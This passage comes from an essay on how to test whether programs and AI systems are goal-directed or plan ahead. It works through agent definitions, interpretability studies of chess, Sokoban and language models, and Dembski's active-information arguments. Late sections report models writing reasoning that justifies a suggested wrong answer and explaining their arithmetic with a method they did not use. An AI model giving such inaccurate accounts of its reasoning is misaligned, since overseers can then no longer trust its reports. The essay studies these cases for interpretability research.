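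These demonstrations compare one reply with another, and a language model draws its words at random. A reply could therefore change by chance, just as the five-rollout program fails the Intentional Agency Experiment in 18% of runs. The banana test is still fairly convincing because the hints point so clearly in one direction. Subtler cases would require collecting many replies with and without the added sentence and comparing how often each kind occurs.

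Ward and colleagues raise another problem, which more samples wouldn't solve. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user claimed to know how to make the explosive already, and named it, the model refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Perhaps the model hadn't connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, as Louis hadn't connected the pedestrian with his uncle. Or perhaps it had, and the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. In the two-door program, guaranteeing an outcome changes only a few numbers in the program's model, but nobody yet knows how to make such an isolated change by adding a sentence to a prompt.

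### Changing what an action leads to

A tester can also keep the goal fixed and change what the actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm, by contrast, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

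Their main example closely resembles the two-door program. A mouse on a patch of ice can go left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew this, it would go left. It should also go left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice made the mouse slip more often than not.

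We can swap the two doors' effects in the same way, so that each door leads to the opposite room 80% of the time. We also add a same-side program, which reads the goal's location and always takes the door on the same side as the goal. It has no model and stores nothing about where the doors lead. The next table shows how often each program takes the correct door, assuming someone records each change in every program that can store it.

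| Program | Goal on the right | Goal moved to the left | Goal on the right, doors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-door program, n = 5 | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Exact planner | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Same-side program | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Experienced learner | 94% | 94% at first, later 6% | 94% at first, later 6% |
| Left-door program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moving the goal distinguishes the same-side program from one that ignores the goal, but not from the exact planner. Swapping the doors distinguishes it from the planner, because the same-side program chooses a door by where the goal is, regardless of whether the door leads there. After the swap, it still walks through the right-hand door and ends up in the wrong room four times out of five.

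By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the two-door program and the exact planner adapt, while the same-side and left-door programs do not. The learner also adapts, but more slowly. Kenton and colleagues explicitly allow a mouse to find out about a change through repeated trials, so adaptation doesn't show that a program predicts anything before it acts.

If an agent fails because of a change it could not have known about, the failure doesn't show that it lacks direction. If someone swaps the real doors without updating the two-door program's model, the program still takes the right door 98% of the time but reaches the goal in only 21% of attempts. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can take into account, from changes made afterwards, which it can't.

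This raises the question of what adapts, the device or the process that made it. They don't consider an ordinary thermostat an agent, because it would keep turning the heater on below a certain temperature even if the heater started cooling the room. They do consider the thermostat together with its design process an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. They say the same of most programs trained by trial and error. The finished program no longer adapts once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different one in a different world.

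The two-door program falls between these cases. A person has to enter the new percentages, but the program then works out which door to take without further help. The program adapts by itself if the percentages count as information it receives, but if they count as part of the program, only the program and the person together adapt. Programmers draw the line between code and data in different places for convenience, so whether the program adapts by itself can't be a deep fact about it. Still, the person entering the percentages doesn't need to know which door is now better, whereas the thermostat's designers would have to work out the new rule themselves.

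In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classification of agents by how they adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. The learner is Skinnerian and the two-door program is Popperian. Elsberry's natural selection fits the Darwinian category, because a species would evolve differently in a different climate. Natural selection would therefore show directed contingency if directed contingency required only adaptation.

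### Describing a system as an agent or a device

Dennett approached the question from the observer's side. In Dennett's terms, we take the physical stance when we predict a system's behavior from its composition and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we predict it by treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

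Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws would. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well takes a huge list of numbers to describe as a device, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. They add that this is true even of a purely reactive network that picks each move without searching ahead.

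They turn the two stances into hypotheses and compare them with Bayes' rule. A device is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is something that usually takes the best action for some goal. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the behaviour on the agent hypothesis, averaged over possible goals and error rates, and M_device is its probability averaged over possible devices.

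Suppose a program takes the right door 20 times in a row with the goal on the right. The five-rollout planner would do this with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and a fair coin with probability of about one in a million, so the run favours the planner over the coin by about 700,000 to 1. But the coin is a weak comparison. A program that always goes to the goal's side is certain to produce the same run, so the run favours that program over the planner by about 1.5 to 1.

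Orseau and colleagues' formulas favour the agent less than the comparison with the coin does. They average over all error rates from 0 to 1 instead of assuming a particular one. If an agent has two actions available each time, its average probability of choosing the best one 20 times out of 20 is 1/21. For a device that faces the same situation every time, averaging over every possible tendency to go right also gives 1/21. So after 20 right doors in a row, the probability that the program is an agent is still 50%, as it was at the start.

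Moving the goal helps distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose the goal is on each side ten times and the program goes to it all 20 times. The agent hypothesis still gives this result a probability of 1/21, since one goal and one error rate cover both sides. A device that can detect the goal's side needs a separate tendency for each side, which gives 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. The probability of an agent rises to 85%. However, this depends on which devices the observer allows. A device described as "take the goal's side, with some unknown error rate" also gives 1/21, which returns the probability of an agent to 50%.

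Kenton and colleagues make the same complaint in general terms. When a system makes only a simple choice, its behaviour already has a very short description, so mentioning a goal can't make that description shorter. Since Orseau and colleagues consider only what the system actually does, they may also classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

Their method works better in richer surroundings. They moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the method classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. It favoured that hypothesis by an even larger factor when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because few devices would have got there at all. After 100 random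 moves, the method gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. The word "device" implies little here, because it covers any behaviour that doesn't look like pursuing one of the four goals.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method classified it as an agent if the agent hypothesis allowed for a change of goal, but would have favoured the device hypothesis if it didn't. Dembski's filter had a similar weakness when the observer left out the program that produced the results. Orseau and colleagues are more open about this, calling their probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

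Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) covers attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, such as the two-door program. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also uses Bayes' rule to decide between agent and device, and discusses giving less weight to goals that take longer to describe. Some such weighting is necessary because an observer who allows complicated enough goals can find one that fits any behaviour, including the rock's.

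### Measuring how goal-directed a program is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the choice between agent and device with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect agents, they take the most random policy that achieves each level of success, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and that level. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the behaviour best.

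In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is "towards the cheese with probability 0.8". This mouse scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. These scores use natural logarithms. In bits, they are 0.278 and 1, the same as the shares of the choice that the goal accounted for in the two-door program with one rollout and in the exact planner. The five-rollout version scores 0.861 bits, which also matches its share. For this simple choice, with the goal equally often on either side, the new score equals the mutual information.

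The two measures differ if the goal never moves. Mutual information is then zero for every program. But if the goal is always on the right, the new score gives a full bit to a program that always takes the right door, because the assumption that it wants to reach the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. Once the goal moves at random, that assumption predicts no better than a guess and the score falls to zero. So even a good measure requires varying the goal.

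Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. The score is zero for a goal that the system can't affect. For example, if both doors led to either room with equal probability, a program's choice of door couldn't affect which room it reached, so it would score zero. A system that does as badly as possible gets the same score as one that does as well as possible, though MacDermott and colleagues suggest optionally making the score negative when a system does badly.

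The test used a small grid world where the agent tries to reach a corner while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it off course. As the agent acted at random more often, its score fell towards zero. Enlarging the target area lowered even the best possible agent's score for reaching it, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But when the method searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and so seemed to be aiming for those particular squares.

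More generally, they acknowledge that any program that never varies its response to a situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes, and recommend goals about the world that leave out the system's own actions. A low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal. They describe the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and say that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

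### How much depends on the observer

The causal definition also depends on what the observer includes in the description. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the description omits what an agent really cares about, their procedure labels whatever leads directly to that thing as the goal. For the two-door program, an observer who recorded doors and rooms, but not whether the program reached its goal, would conclude that the goal was to be in a particular room. MacDermott and colleagues' post on the causal view gives the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a description that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden.

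Observers choose which variables to describe, but this doesn't make the verdict arbitrary, because their choice doesn't affect what happens to those variables when someone moves the goal or swaps the doors. Two people who start with different probabilities for "agent" and "device" will still see the two-door program switch to the left door. This is a good reason to base "directed" on what a program would do after a change, and to use the statistical measures to estimate this.

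The intentional stance is less reliable for changes that nobody has tried. In the comments on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah notes that treating a system as an agent may predict its behaviour well in every situation so far, and asks why this should continue in a new one. jbkjr replies that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations too, but agrees that we need further assumptions about how the system works to expect that they will. For example, if we assume that the same-side program wants to reach the goal, we correctly predict every door it takes while the doors lead mostly to their own sides, but get every door wrong once somebody swaps them.

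Testing more changes exposes more rules of this kind, but a programmer can always write a longer rule that handles those changes too. With two positions for the goal and two arrangements of the doors, there are only four situations. A programmer could work out the better door for each one and store the four answers in a table. By looking up these answers, the program would follow the goal when it moved and change doors when somebody swapped them, just as the exact planner does.

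## Testing for foresight

The program with the table of four answers takes the same doors as the exact planner, but only the planner has foresight. The table program predicts nothing when it runs, because the programmer worked out beforehand where each door would lead.

Many things besides the thermostat reach goals without predicting anything. A man who drives to his old office on the first morning of a new job is following a habit that got him to work for years. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. This rule evolved because hatchlings that followed it tended to reach the water. They don't have to predict where the light will lead, and near a lit road the same rule takes them inland.

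### The devaluation test

Psychologists have a standard way to tell a habit from an action guided by an expected outcome. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. To make the pellets unpleasant, the experimenters followed them with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets and pressed the lever less than rats that had received the pellets and the injections at separate times.

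These rats had never become ill after pressing the lever. To press less, a rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that the lever brings pellets, and that pellets are now unpleasant. A habit can't produce this change, because it only connects the sight of the lever with pressing, and nothing has happened at the lever to weaken that connection. Experimenters normally stop the lever from delivering food during the test, because otherwise a rat acting from habit could get a pellet it disliked and learn from that to press less.

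A rat that feels ill or full might press a lever less simply because it does less of everything. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version of the test that deals with this problem by using two levers, each of which produced a different food. Before the test, the rats ate their fill of one food, which made it less appealing than the other. For the first five minutes, neither lever delivered anything, and the rats pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever. This happened in all three groups in the study, which had different drug treatments.

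Other rats act from habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed levers as much as rats without one while the levers delivered nothing. Once the pellets returned, the rats with the aversion pressed less. The same animal can also show habit in one action and foresight in another. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that kept pressing a lever after their food had lost its value but visited the food tray less often. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular action involves foresight than whether an animal has it.

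Researchers can also add the test to mazes, as *Place vs. Response Learning* explains. A rat that still runs to the food after the food has lost its value is running out of habit, while one that stops was running for the food. In Dembski's example of a rat that has learned a maze, both kinds of rat would take the turns that the psychologist worked out beforehand, and so would have Dembski's three marks of agency, but only the second kind would take those turns because of what it expects at the end.

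### Moving the goal

The same idea works on the two-door program if someone moves the goal from the right-hand room to the left-hand one, updates any program that stores the goal's location, and looks only at the next door the program chooses.

The planner with five rollouts takes the left door on this first attempt with probability 0.98, without having to fail at the right door first. The trial-and-error learner, with ε at 0.1, takes the left door only 5% of the time, because the right door still has the better record. A first attempt through the left door is therefore about 20 times as likely from the planner as from the learner, and three such results in separate trials are more than 7,000 times as likely.

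The first attempt after the move matters most when the learner is quick. A learner that repeats its last door until it fails and then switches takes the left door 20% of the time before the move and on the first attempt after it. From the second attempt on, it takes the left door 80% of the time. Each choice is independent of the one before, so its list of doors then looks exactly like that of the planner with one rollout per door. The two lists differ only on the first attempt.

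The figures below show how often each program takes the left door after the move. They come from arithmetic on these invented programs, not from an experiment.

| Program | First attempt | Second attempt | Predicts where a door leads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-door program, n = 5 | 98% | 98% | Yes |
| Two-door program, n = 1 | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Learner that switches after a failure | 20% | 80% | No |
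| Learner with a long record | 5% | 5% | No |
| Same-side program | 100% | 100% | No |
| Table of four answers | 100% | 100% | No |

The last two rows show that the test is weaker for programs than for rats. Nothing in a rat's ancestry links the left lever with one particular food, and the food lost its value only after training, so neither evolution nor habit could have supplied the right response. A program that passes the moved-goal test can't have learned its response from new failures, but it could still be following a rule that a programmer wrote in advance for that very change.

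We can determine whether a written program has foresight by reading its code. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. In the two-door program, each plan is a single door, the rollouts evaluate it, and the program chooses a door by comparing the two counts. We can also check the last condition by overwriting the counts just before the comparison. If we make the left door's count higher, the program goes left.

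### Testing candidates in a model or in the world

A genetic algorithm can work with or without foresight. Suppose a program has to pass through twenty pairs of doors in a row, and a genetic algorithm breeds lists of twenty doors. One version scores each list by walking through the real doors. The other scores each list in a model and only then walks through the doors on the best list. Both versions combine lists and change them at random in the same way, so the random changes are equally blind.

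The first version carries out every list before it has any evidence about that list, so it learns by trial and error over generations. The second looks ahead, because it chooses its walk based on what the model predicted. Moving the goal would show the difference. Given a new map, the second version could breed a new list before taking a step, while the first would have to make more real walks.

Natural selection works like the first version, since a brown hare has to live or die on the snowy hillside before its colour can affect the next generation. Adding foresight to the definition of directed contingency therefore excludes natural selection but not the two-door program.

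### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have to run experiments to look for foresight in a trained network. They record the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and train a simple program called a probe to read specific information from them. If the probe succeeds, the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, they have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

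Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The program combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, but the team removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing ones that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it has computed about h4, where the rook will land two moves later. To test this, the team made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that affected which move the network preferred. They ran the network on the changed position and copied the activations for one square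 into a run on the original position.

In one of the later layers, copying the activations for the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The team also measured the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had changed. Those effects averaged only 0.55.

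They also found a single connection that often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the strength of this connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In another experiment, blocking the network's use of information about what the piece would do after the third move had at least as large an effect in 60% of the puzzles they tried it on. A probe could read the third move's destination from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from a network with random numbers in place of trained ones.

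This is good evidence that the network chooses some moves partly because of what would follow. The team picked positions that are hard to play without looking ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network does this. The team also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several, as the two-door program compares two doors. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies the same network and identifies more parts of it involved in look-ahead.

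More seriously, the network can look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Almost half of these ended in checkmate. When they repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles, they found the look-ahead working much as before.

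The later layers seem to have replaced the correct moves with safer-looking ones. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to put less weight on threats from the opponent, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. A separate output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

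In these puzzles, the network computes the consequences of a good move but plays a different one. By the definition of foresight used here, the move it plays doesn't show foresight, or at least not the foresight that the experimenters found. The case is like that of the man who knows he has a new job but drives to his old office. A test for foresight therefore has to show that the action in question depended on the prediction, not only that the network made one.

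### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the video game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked targets. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without anyone giving it a model of it. Such programs are called model-free, which would suggest they can't plan.

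The team trained probes to predict, from the activations for each square of the grid, whether the player would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would next leave it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the grid, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some of these routes changed after running into an obstacle.

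To test whether the routes mattered, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then altered its activations so that the squares on the short route carried the pattern for "never", and the start of the long route carried the pattern for going that way. They did this on 200 levels with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box.

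| Change to the activations | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from trained probes | 90–99% | 56–81% |
| Random patterns of similar strength | 28–34% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Results with the random patterns varied widely from pattern to pattern, but the trained patterns did better in every layer. This is close to overwriting the counts in the two-door program, because the experimenters changed the plan and the behaviour changed as a result.

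When the team made the network stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes they decoded with the probes became more accurate. The extra time also helped the network solve more levels, and this benefit emerged during training at about the same point as the probes began to decode its plans well.

The probes read where the player is going, which could be a stored route rather than a prediction, and the evidence that the network evaluates its routes consists mostly of examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answer part of this objection for a Sokoban network by partly working out how it plans. They found that some of its learned numbers encode how each action changes a position, so the network learned part of a model even though its design and training are called "model-free". The network extends routes forwards from the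 boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so that another route can take over.

### Rhymes that a language model plans

Because a language model produces one token at a time, it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, says its researchers initially guessed that Claude did something like this. Lindsey and colleagues tested the guess in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

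*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarises research that found activation patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" in the model at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both patterns and added one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a word in this way made the line end with that word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

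A model doesn't necessarily plan the words it will produce later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but continuing the series takes no planning. They therefore set two conditions. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to write that word (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that leads up to it (backward planning). The second condition is closer to foresight, because the model then selects its earlier words to lead up to a later one.

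They tested this with the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Among the open Qwen-3 models they studied in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reliably wrote "an" where it belonged, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Removing the patterns for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an". Strengthening those patterns fivefold made "an" more likely in models that had failed to write it.

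Longer plans were harder to find. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the patterns for one rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line with those for another. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while without interference they rhymed about 60% of couplets. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so in couplets the models showed forward planning but little backward planning.

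Two other papers from 2026 differ on how common even forward planning is. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, could change the rhymes of many models by altering their activations. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models. But when they swapped activations between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information.

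Jacopin tried the line-break experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a rhyme word worked almost exclusively at the last token before the rhyme, where it directly influences the next word. In the final test, he replaced everything the model computed at the line break with what it computed for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. He considers this a limit on where the original result applies rather than a refutation, since his models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

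Model size and test method may both explain part of the disagreement. Adding a strong artificial pattern can show that a model is able to use a planned word, even if the model seldom produces such a strong pattern by itself. Swapping activations between two natural runs is a better test of what the model normally does. Of the models that Jacopin and Ma and Rui tested this way, only Gemma-3-27B relied on a planned rhyme.

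### Whether written plans are causes

Foresight still needs testing when a language-model agent writes out its plan before acting, as it often does, because the plan may not have influenced the action. The agent that rejected the 9:10 train in writing might have booked the earlier one anyway, and the sentence may only have been a plausible thing to write first.

Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and others in which people nudged a model towards a wrong answer. The model often wrote out reasoning that justified that answer, as if it had reached it independently. Maar and colleagues also cite later experiments by Chen and others that found the same in newer models trained to reason at length.

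Explanations that a model gives afterwards can be wrong too. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum, working out its last digit separately, and combining the two. When asked how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. That explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have caused the answer. A plan written beforehand can affect the action, and experiments can test whether it does.

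In the train example, someone could change the agent's sentence to say that the 9:10 would arrive in time, leave the rest of the text alone and let the agent continue. Because the agent draws its tokens at random, the test would need many runs with each version of the sentence. If the agent booked the earlier train in 90 of 100 runs with the original sentence and 30 of 100 with the altered one, the sentence would have made a large difference. If it still booked the earlier train in 85 of 100 runs with the altered sentence, the difference would be small.

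A small difference wouldn't show that the agent lacked foresight, though. The timetable is still in the text, and the agent may have consulted it again and ignored the false sentence. One would also have to change the arrival time in the timetable before the agent wrote anything. If that changed the booking, the booking would depend on the arrival time, even if it didn't depend on the sentence about it.

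Invented reasons can also be evidence of another kind of planning. Maar and colleagues point out that a model that justifies a suggested answer must already be considering that answer before it writes the justification. It then chooses words that lead up to the answer, as a poet leads up to a rhyme, even though the written reasoning would be misleading about why the model gave that answer.

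## Whose goal the program pursues

The two-door program takes a door because its model predicts that the door will lead to the goal. Dembski could accept this and still deny that the program chose anything, because a person wrote its code and entered the door percentages and the location of the goal. In that case, the programmer directed the choice of door. According to Wein, Dembski calls this derived intentionality.

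There are three ways to argue that the goal isn't the program's own. Perhaps all the program's useful information comes from the programmer. Perhaps the program can't intend anything, because it can't think of itself as "I". Or perhaps nothing can go well or badly for it, so it has no goals of its own. Each argument is worth testing on people too, since they also act on information and goals that came from elsewhere.

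### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, turn the argument about information into a measurement. They compare a search that has some help with a blind search for the same thing. If the blind search succeeds with probability p and the assisted search with probability q, then the help is worth

I₊ = log₂(q/p)

bits, which they call active information. The biologist Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, quotes Dembski as saying that the article supports intelligent design, because it argues that unguided evolution doesn't create information.

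One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses have an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening it. Someone who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to try, so eight guesses have an 8 in 3,125 chance. That chance is 32 times as high, so the tip provides log₂ 32 = 5 bits of active information. A false tip makes the search worse than blind guessing, so its active information is negative.

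For the two-door program, the blind search is a coin toss, which picks the door on the goal's side half the time. With five rollouts per door, the program picks that door with probability 0.980, so its active information is log₂(0.980/0.5), or 0.97 bits. The next table shows the same calculation for some of the other invented programs, with the goal in the right-hand room.

| Program | Chance of taking the right door | Active information in bits | Who or what supplied the help |
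|---|---|---|---|
| Two-door program, n = 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | The person who entered the goal and the percentages |
| Two-door program, n = 5 | 0.980 | 0.97 | The same person |
| Two-door program, n = 5, goal entered on the wrong side | 0.0196 | −4.67 | The same person, by mistake |
| Exact planner | 1 | 1 | The same person |
| Program that always takes the right door | 1 | 1 | The programmer, who picked the door |
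| Trial-and-error learner, first attempt | 0.50 | 0 | Nobody |
| Trial-and-error learner, experienced | 0.95 | 0.93 | Its own attempts at the doors |

Dembski and Marks write that such information comes from the programmer, who decides how knowledge about the problem gets into the search. They complain that people who simulate evolution often give the algorithm full credit for solving a problem, without measuring how hard the problem was or how much help the algorithm had. The complaint is reasonable, since it isn't surprising that the two-door program finds the goal when the programmer has typed in the goal's location.

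But the formula contains only two success rates, so it doesn't depend on where the help came from. *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) sets out ways to estimate active information from repeated runs of an algorithm, so an observer could estimate it without reading the code or knowing who wrote it. The exact planner and the program that always goes right both get 1 bit, although only the planner works out which door to take.

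Active information can also increase when the programmer contributes nothing new. The two-door program's active information rises from 0.68 to 0.97 bits when it runs five rollouts per door instead of one, with the same goal and the same percentages. Dembski and Marks also count the gain from repeated guessing. When success is unlikely, making Q guesses instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits, so 1,024 guesses add about 10 bits even if nobody knows anything about the target. Montañez, Ewert and colleagues (2010), in *A vivisection of the ev computer organism*, describe search algorithms as mining active information from the resources they have, some better than others. This description seems fair, but it means that part of the credit for the active information belongs to the search itself.

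Suppose a new courier can take either of two roads, and her boss tells her which one is usually clear. She then takes the faster road nearly every time. Her active information came from her boss, but she still chooses the road.

### The No Free Lunch theorems

Dembski and Marks think that a program needs such help, and they rely partly on the No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. According to these theorems, any two search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems.

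For example, three boxes in a row may each contain a coin or be empty, which gives eight possible arrangements. A search that opens the middle box first finds a coin there in four of them, and so does a search that opens an end box first. A search that opens two boxes finds at least one coin in six of the eight, however it uses the first result to pick the second box, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

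Now suppose that a box with a coin is always next to another box with a coin. Only four arrangements remain: no coins, coins in the left two boxes, coins in the right two, and coins in all three. A search that starts with the middle box finds a coin there in three of the four arrangements, while one that starts with an end box finds a coin there in only two. The searches are no longer equally good, because the problem's structure suits one of them better.

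Wein lists the conditions that the theorems require. The algorithm may use only the arrangement of the possible solutions and the scores of those it has already tried. There must be a finite number of solutions and possible scores, and the algorithm must never try the same solution twice. The scores may change over time, but not in response to what the algorithm does. With S solutions and F possible scores, there are F^S ways of assigning scores to solutions, and the theorems average over all of them. In nearly all of these, neighbouring solutions have unrelated scores. As a result, a program that always moves to the worst neighbouring solution does as well on average as one that always moves to the best.

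Wein objects that real problems aren't a random sample from this enormous set. Physical laws are mostly regular, so a small change usually has a small effect. Swapping two neighbouring stops on a delivery route, for example, usually changes its length only slightly, and a search that keeps small improvements can take advantage of this.

The two-door program doesn't meet the first condition, because its model predicts where each door leads, so the theorems don't apply to it. They do support the modest claim that the program needs some knowledge of the problem to do better than the coin. If the goal is equally likely to be on either side and a program has no information about which side, it takes the correct door half the time whatever rule it follows.

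Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, ask how hard it is to find a good search. They prove that the difficulty rises exponentially with the amount of active information one wants. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) has a similar result, that at most one in 2ᵇ possible search strategies gives b bits or more, which for 10 bits is at most one in 1,024. The paper concludes that people who know nothing about a problem are unlikely to find a good way of solving it by chance. But programmers usually know something about the problem, and some programs can learn things their programmers don't know.

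The question of where a good search came from also applies to people. Very few of the possible arrangements of a brain would be good at finding food, and a person's brain got its arrangement from evolution, upbringing and school. If a choice belonged to whatever supplied the information behind it, most of the courier's choices would belong to her parents and teachers. Dembski, who thinks a designer was involved in the origin of living things, would have to give that designer much of the credit for her choices.

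Dembski could reply that a human mind adds something no physical process can supply. Wein suspects that Dembski believes something like this, since Dembski counts rats as intelligent agents but not computers, however inventive their output. Consciousness is the only difference Wein can think of that would explain this. If so, Dembski's objection to programs depends on a belief about minds that measuring information won't settle.

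### The checkers-playing networks

Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel evolved neural networks that played checkers well, without building in any knowledge of how to do so. According to Wein, they started with 15 networks with random settings, which received only basic facts about the pieces on the board. These produced 15 offspring with random variations, and each of the 30 networks played five games as red against random opponents. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2. The 15 networks with the highest totals survived, and the process was repeated.

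Chellapilla and Fogel report in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* that their program became competitive with human experts over several hundred generations. It used only the positions of the pieces and the difference between the two sides' pieces.

Dembski said the programmers had put the information in by keeping the same criterion for winning in every generation. Wein answers that this was simply the easiest choice, and estimates how much information it could have contributed. Suppose the program had drawn six random numbers to set the lowest and highest possible scores for a win, a draw and a loss. The networks would have learned to play well if every possible score for a win was higher than every score for a draw, and every score for a draw was higher than every score for a loss. Only one of the 720 possible orders of six numbers meets this condition,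 so choosing it contributes log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits. Wein would add a few bits because not all such scoring systems work equally well. By Dembski's way of counting, the finished networks had more than 500 bits.

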